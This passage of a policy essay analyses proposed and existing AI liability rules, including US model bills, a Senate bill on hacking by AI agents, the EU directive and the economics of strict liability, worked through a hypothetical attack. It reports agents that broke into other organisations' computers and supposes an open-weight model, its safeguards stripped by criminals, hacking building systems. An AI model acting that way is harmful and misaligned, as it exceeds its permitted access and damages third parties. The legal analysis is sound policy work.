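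In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, published two model bills for American states, neither of which has any force until a legislature passes it. One of them, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. In deciding whether a model was defective, a court would consider the developer's tests before release, its monitoring afterwards, and whether people could easily remove the safeguards. A developer would have to keep its test results for six years, and if it could not produce them, the court could assume they would have counted against it.

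The developer could avoid liability if someone else had substantially altered the model and the alteration caused the harm. But this exception would not cover alterations that the developer knew, or should have known, the model's release would make possible. Those would include removing the safeguards, so the exception would rarely help an open-weight developer.

The bill would also cancel indemnities like those in developers' contracts. If a victim won a claim under this law, the letter-writing company would no longer have to pay the developer's share. The institute's reason is that developers have almost exclusive access to the design choices, training data and test results that decide whether a model is safe. BSA made a similar argument about what each company knows, but used it to support keeping developers' duties narrow. Both have a point, because developers know more about the model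 while deployers know more about the customers. The bill accounts for this by making deployers liable too and having courts consider what each company knew when dividing the damages.

### Liability without fault or defect

The Future of Life Institute's other model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), is much harsher on developers. It would declare developing and releasing frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. A developer would have to pay for any catastrophe its model caused, even if the model had no defect and the developer had taken every reasonable precaution.

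Under the bill, catastrophic harm includes 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The 100 deaths can be a total over 12 months and across a developer's models, so a company with a billion users could reach that number through separate accidents.

Under this law, a developer that published a model's weights would be liable for five years for any "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophe caused by the model or a model derived from it. Deployers and users would not be liable under it, though victims could still sue them under other laws.

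The exemption for deployers is hard to reconcile with graded responsibility. A deployer that switched off a safeguard to save money could be far more to blame for a disaster than the developer. The institute can answer that a victim should not have to work out which of six companies was at fault before anyone pays her. The exemption also would not stop her from suing the deployer for negligence.

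### Hacking by AI agents

Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy wrote a bill for a narrower problem. During 2026, developers admitted that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that existing law may not give a clear way to hold the companies liable. American hacking law was a poor fit partly because prosecutors may have to prove intent, as the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing on 30 September. Legislators wrote that standard with human criminals in mind.

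The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend that law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, confirms that the senators have introduced the bill with both criminal and civil liability. The test for developers is somewhat unclear. Hawley had promised a bill against "reckless" design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). But 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, reports that a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack, which is closer to carelessness than recklessness. The difference matters a great deal to executives, who Murphy said could go to prison.

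### A $1.2 billion attack

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a frontier model. It has published its safety reports and followed its own protocol, but never tested what the model does once someone removes the safeguards. A court would consider this omission careless but not reckless.

Six months later, criminals download the model, remove its safeguards and tell it to extort money from property companies. The altered model breaks into the systems that control thousands of buildings on its own and turns on the sprinklers. Nobody is hurt, but the water does $900 million of damage to warehouses and shops and $300 million to people's homes and belongings. The criminals have no money that anyone can find. The table assumes that each rule is in force where the damage happened and covers this model.

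| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | What the developer would owe | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Existing American law | Possibly all $1.2 billion | Whether the criminals' choice relieves the developer |
| White House framework | Recommendation to Congress | Probably nothing | Whether a careless release is the developer's own conduct or part of the criminals' "use" |
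| Illinois SB 3444 | Stalled since May | Nothing if the shield applies, otherwise the same as under negligence | Whether the criminals' instructions were "meaningful human intervention" |
| Senate duty of care | Under negotiation in September, with no public text | Unknown | Whether victims could sue, and whether they would keep their claims under state law |
| EU directive | Applies from 9 December | At most $300 million | Whether the model was defective, and whether publishing it was a commercial activity |
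| Product liability model bill | Not law | Probably all $1.2 billion | Whether the developer's conduct was a proximate cause, given what the criminals did |
| ARCH Act model bill | Not law | Almost certainly all $1.2 billion | Whether this attack was "reasonably foreseeable" |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Introduced in the Senate | Probably damages, and perhaps criminal penalties | Whether carelessness is enough, and whether the developer answers for an agent that others altered |

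The Illinois bill shields the developer only if the model acted without meaningful human intervention. If the criminals chose each building themselves, the shield would not apply and the victims could sue for negligence, but if they gave one instruction and left the model to carry it out, the developer would be protected. Most views of intervening choice imply the opposite, because a criminal who directs every step takes more of the blame away from the developer.

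In the EU, the warehouse owners could not claim. The families could, but they would have to prove a defect, and the directive's exemption for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity might block their claim. A company that gives its weights away to attract customers to its paid services is probably acting commercially, but the directive does not mention that case.

The developer could also argue that the model became defective only when the criminals altered it. That defence fails if the alteration was substantial and within the "manufacturer's control", which includes changes by others that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". A licence that lets everyone modify the model looks like consent. The developer would answer that the licence also forbids crime, and courts will have to decide whether the permission to modify or the ban on crime matters more.

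The ARCH Act's open-weight rule covers "high-capability" models, a term the Act never defines but which presumably means frontier models. The $1 billion damage threshold could matter more in practice. If the sprinklers had done $950 million of damage, the victims would have had no claim under the Act unless they could show some other catastrophic harm, such as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

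### The economic case for strict liability

The ARCH Act's findings give three reasons for treating frontier AI like blasting: it can cause grave harm, reasonable care cannot remove the risk, and a few companies profit from it. The institute wants those companies to bear the cost because their activity creates the risk.

Economists have a more precise version of this argument, which Steven Shavell set out formally in 1980. Negligence law encourages people to be careful, but it gives them no reason to do a dangerous thing less often, since careful people pay nothing when harm occurs anyway. Strict liability makes them pay for that harm too, so they have a reason to do the dangerous thing less often.

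Suppose publishing the model carries a 2% chance of the $1.2 billion attack, an average loss of $24 million. Running a $10 million test with the safeguards removed, and making the resulting repairs, would halve the chance to 1% and the average loss to $12 million. The test is worth doing, and the threat of a negligence claim should lead the developer to do it.

The developer must then decide whether to publish the model, which would earn it an extra $5 million, or keep it on its own servers, where, for simplicity, there is no risk of such an attack. Under negligence law it would publish, because it has been careful and would owe nothing if the attack happened. The public would bear the average loss of $12 million. Under strict liability the developer would bear that loss itself, so it would keep the model on its servers.

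Strict liability also helps when a court can't tell what a careful developer would have done. The victims of the sprinkler attack might never learn which test the developer skipped, and a jury might not know whether the test was standard practice. Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, although he thinks existing common law is flexible enough to handle many new cases.

### Insurance, lost benefits and open weights

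Insurers set prices from many similar past losses, and there has never been a loss like the sprinkler attack. An insurer that does not know whether the chance of such an attack is 1% or 5% does not know whether to charge $12 million or $60 million, and it may refuse to sell a policy at all. One flaw could also let criminals attack thousands of buildings at once, so the insurer could not count on most of its customers having no losses in a given year.

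A developer without insurance can lose only what it has, so strict liability would give poorer companies less reason to be careful. If a developer is worth $300 million, a 1% chance of the attack costs it $3 million on average, which is less than the $5 million it gains by publishing. Strict liability would therefore fail to deter it, and most of the victims would get nothing.

A legislature could deal with this by making developers buy a minimum amount of insurance and share the cost of anything larger. Operators of American nuclear power stations do something similar: each buys private insurance, and all of them contribute if an accident costs more, up to a limit. If developers didn't have to pay, the families and warehouse owners, or their own insurers, would. Property insurers already spread such losses over millions of customers without an expensive lawsuit, which is an argument for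 leaving the losses there, but the developer would then have no financial reason to prevent the next attack.

Strict liability may also stop useful releases, because a developer pays for all the harm from a model but receives only part of the benefit. In the example, suppose publishing the weights would be worth $30 million to researchers and small businesses who pay nothing for them. Publication would then bring $35 million in benefits for an average loss of $12 million, so it should go ahead. Under strict liability, however, the developer would compare its own $5 million gain with the $12 million loss and decide not to publish.

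The best objection to strict liability for open weights is that companies that cannot bear the risk may treat it as a ban. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have asked policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they think strengthen defences and increase transparency, according to 葉. Amodei doubts that open models help defenders more than attackers, though Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain if there were fewer open ones.

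The ARCH Act partly meets the objection. It covers only developers with very large training runs, only catastrophic harm, and only the first five years after release. Most people who publish models would never owe anything under it. A legislature could also exempt a model that adds little to what anybody can already download, or pay for part of the insurance when a release has large public benefits. Either change would complicate the law, and courts would have to judge how much a model adds, which is hard to measure.

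At the September hearing, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst warned against falling behind China. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. The ARCH Act would apply to foreign developers whose models people can use in the state, but an Ohio court would have trouble collecting $1.2 billion from a company in Beijing. American developers could end up paying for risks that their Chinese competitors ignore. That is a reason to make importers and large distributors share liability for foreign models, as the EU does with importers. However, a model that people download free from abroad may have no importer.

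### What liability implies about blame

The developer in the sprinkler case was careless and is to blame for that whichever law applies. If SB 3444 protected it from liability, the developer would not have to compensate the victims, but it should still give them an explanation and probably an apology. Legislators may shield a company because they want its products or fear its bankruptcy, and neither reason depends on whether the company behaved well.

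A second developer might run every sensible test, find no problem and publish its model for good reasons, and the same attack could still follow. Under the ARCH Act, that developer would owe the same $1.2 billion, although it had done nothing wrong.

A negligence verdict is better evidence of blame because a court has examined what the developer did. It is not proof, because a court can hold people liable even when they did their honest best, like the farmer with the hayrick. A settlement like the one in *Garcia* is weaker evidence than a verdict, because companies often settle to avoid the expense and publicity of a trial.

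A criminal conviction is meant to express blame, so legislators should be more careful about when they allow one. If 葉 is right about the test in Hawley and Murphy's bill, an executive could go to prison for failing to provide reasonable safeguards when she should have known that an agent could hack. Most serious crimes require intent or at least recklessness. It would be fairer to make the company pay when it was careless, and to reserve prison for executives who knew about the danger and released the agent anyway.
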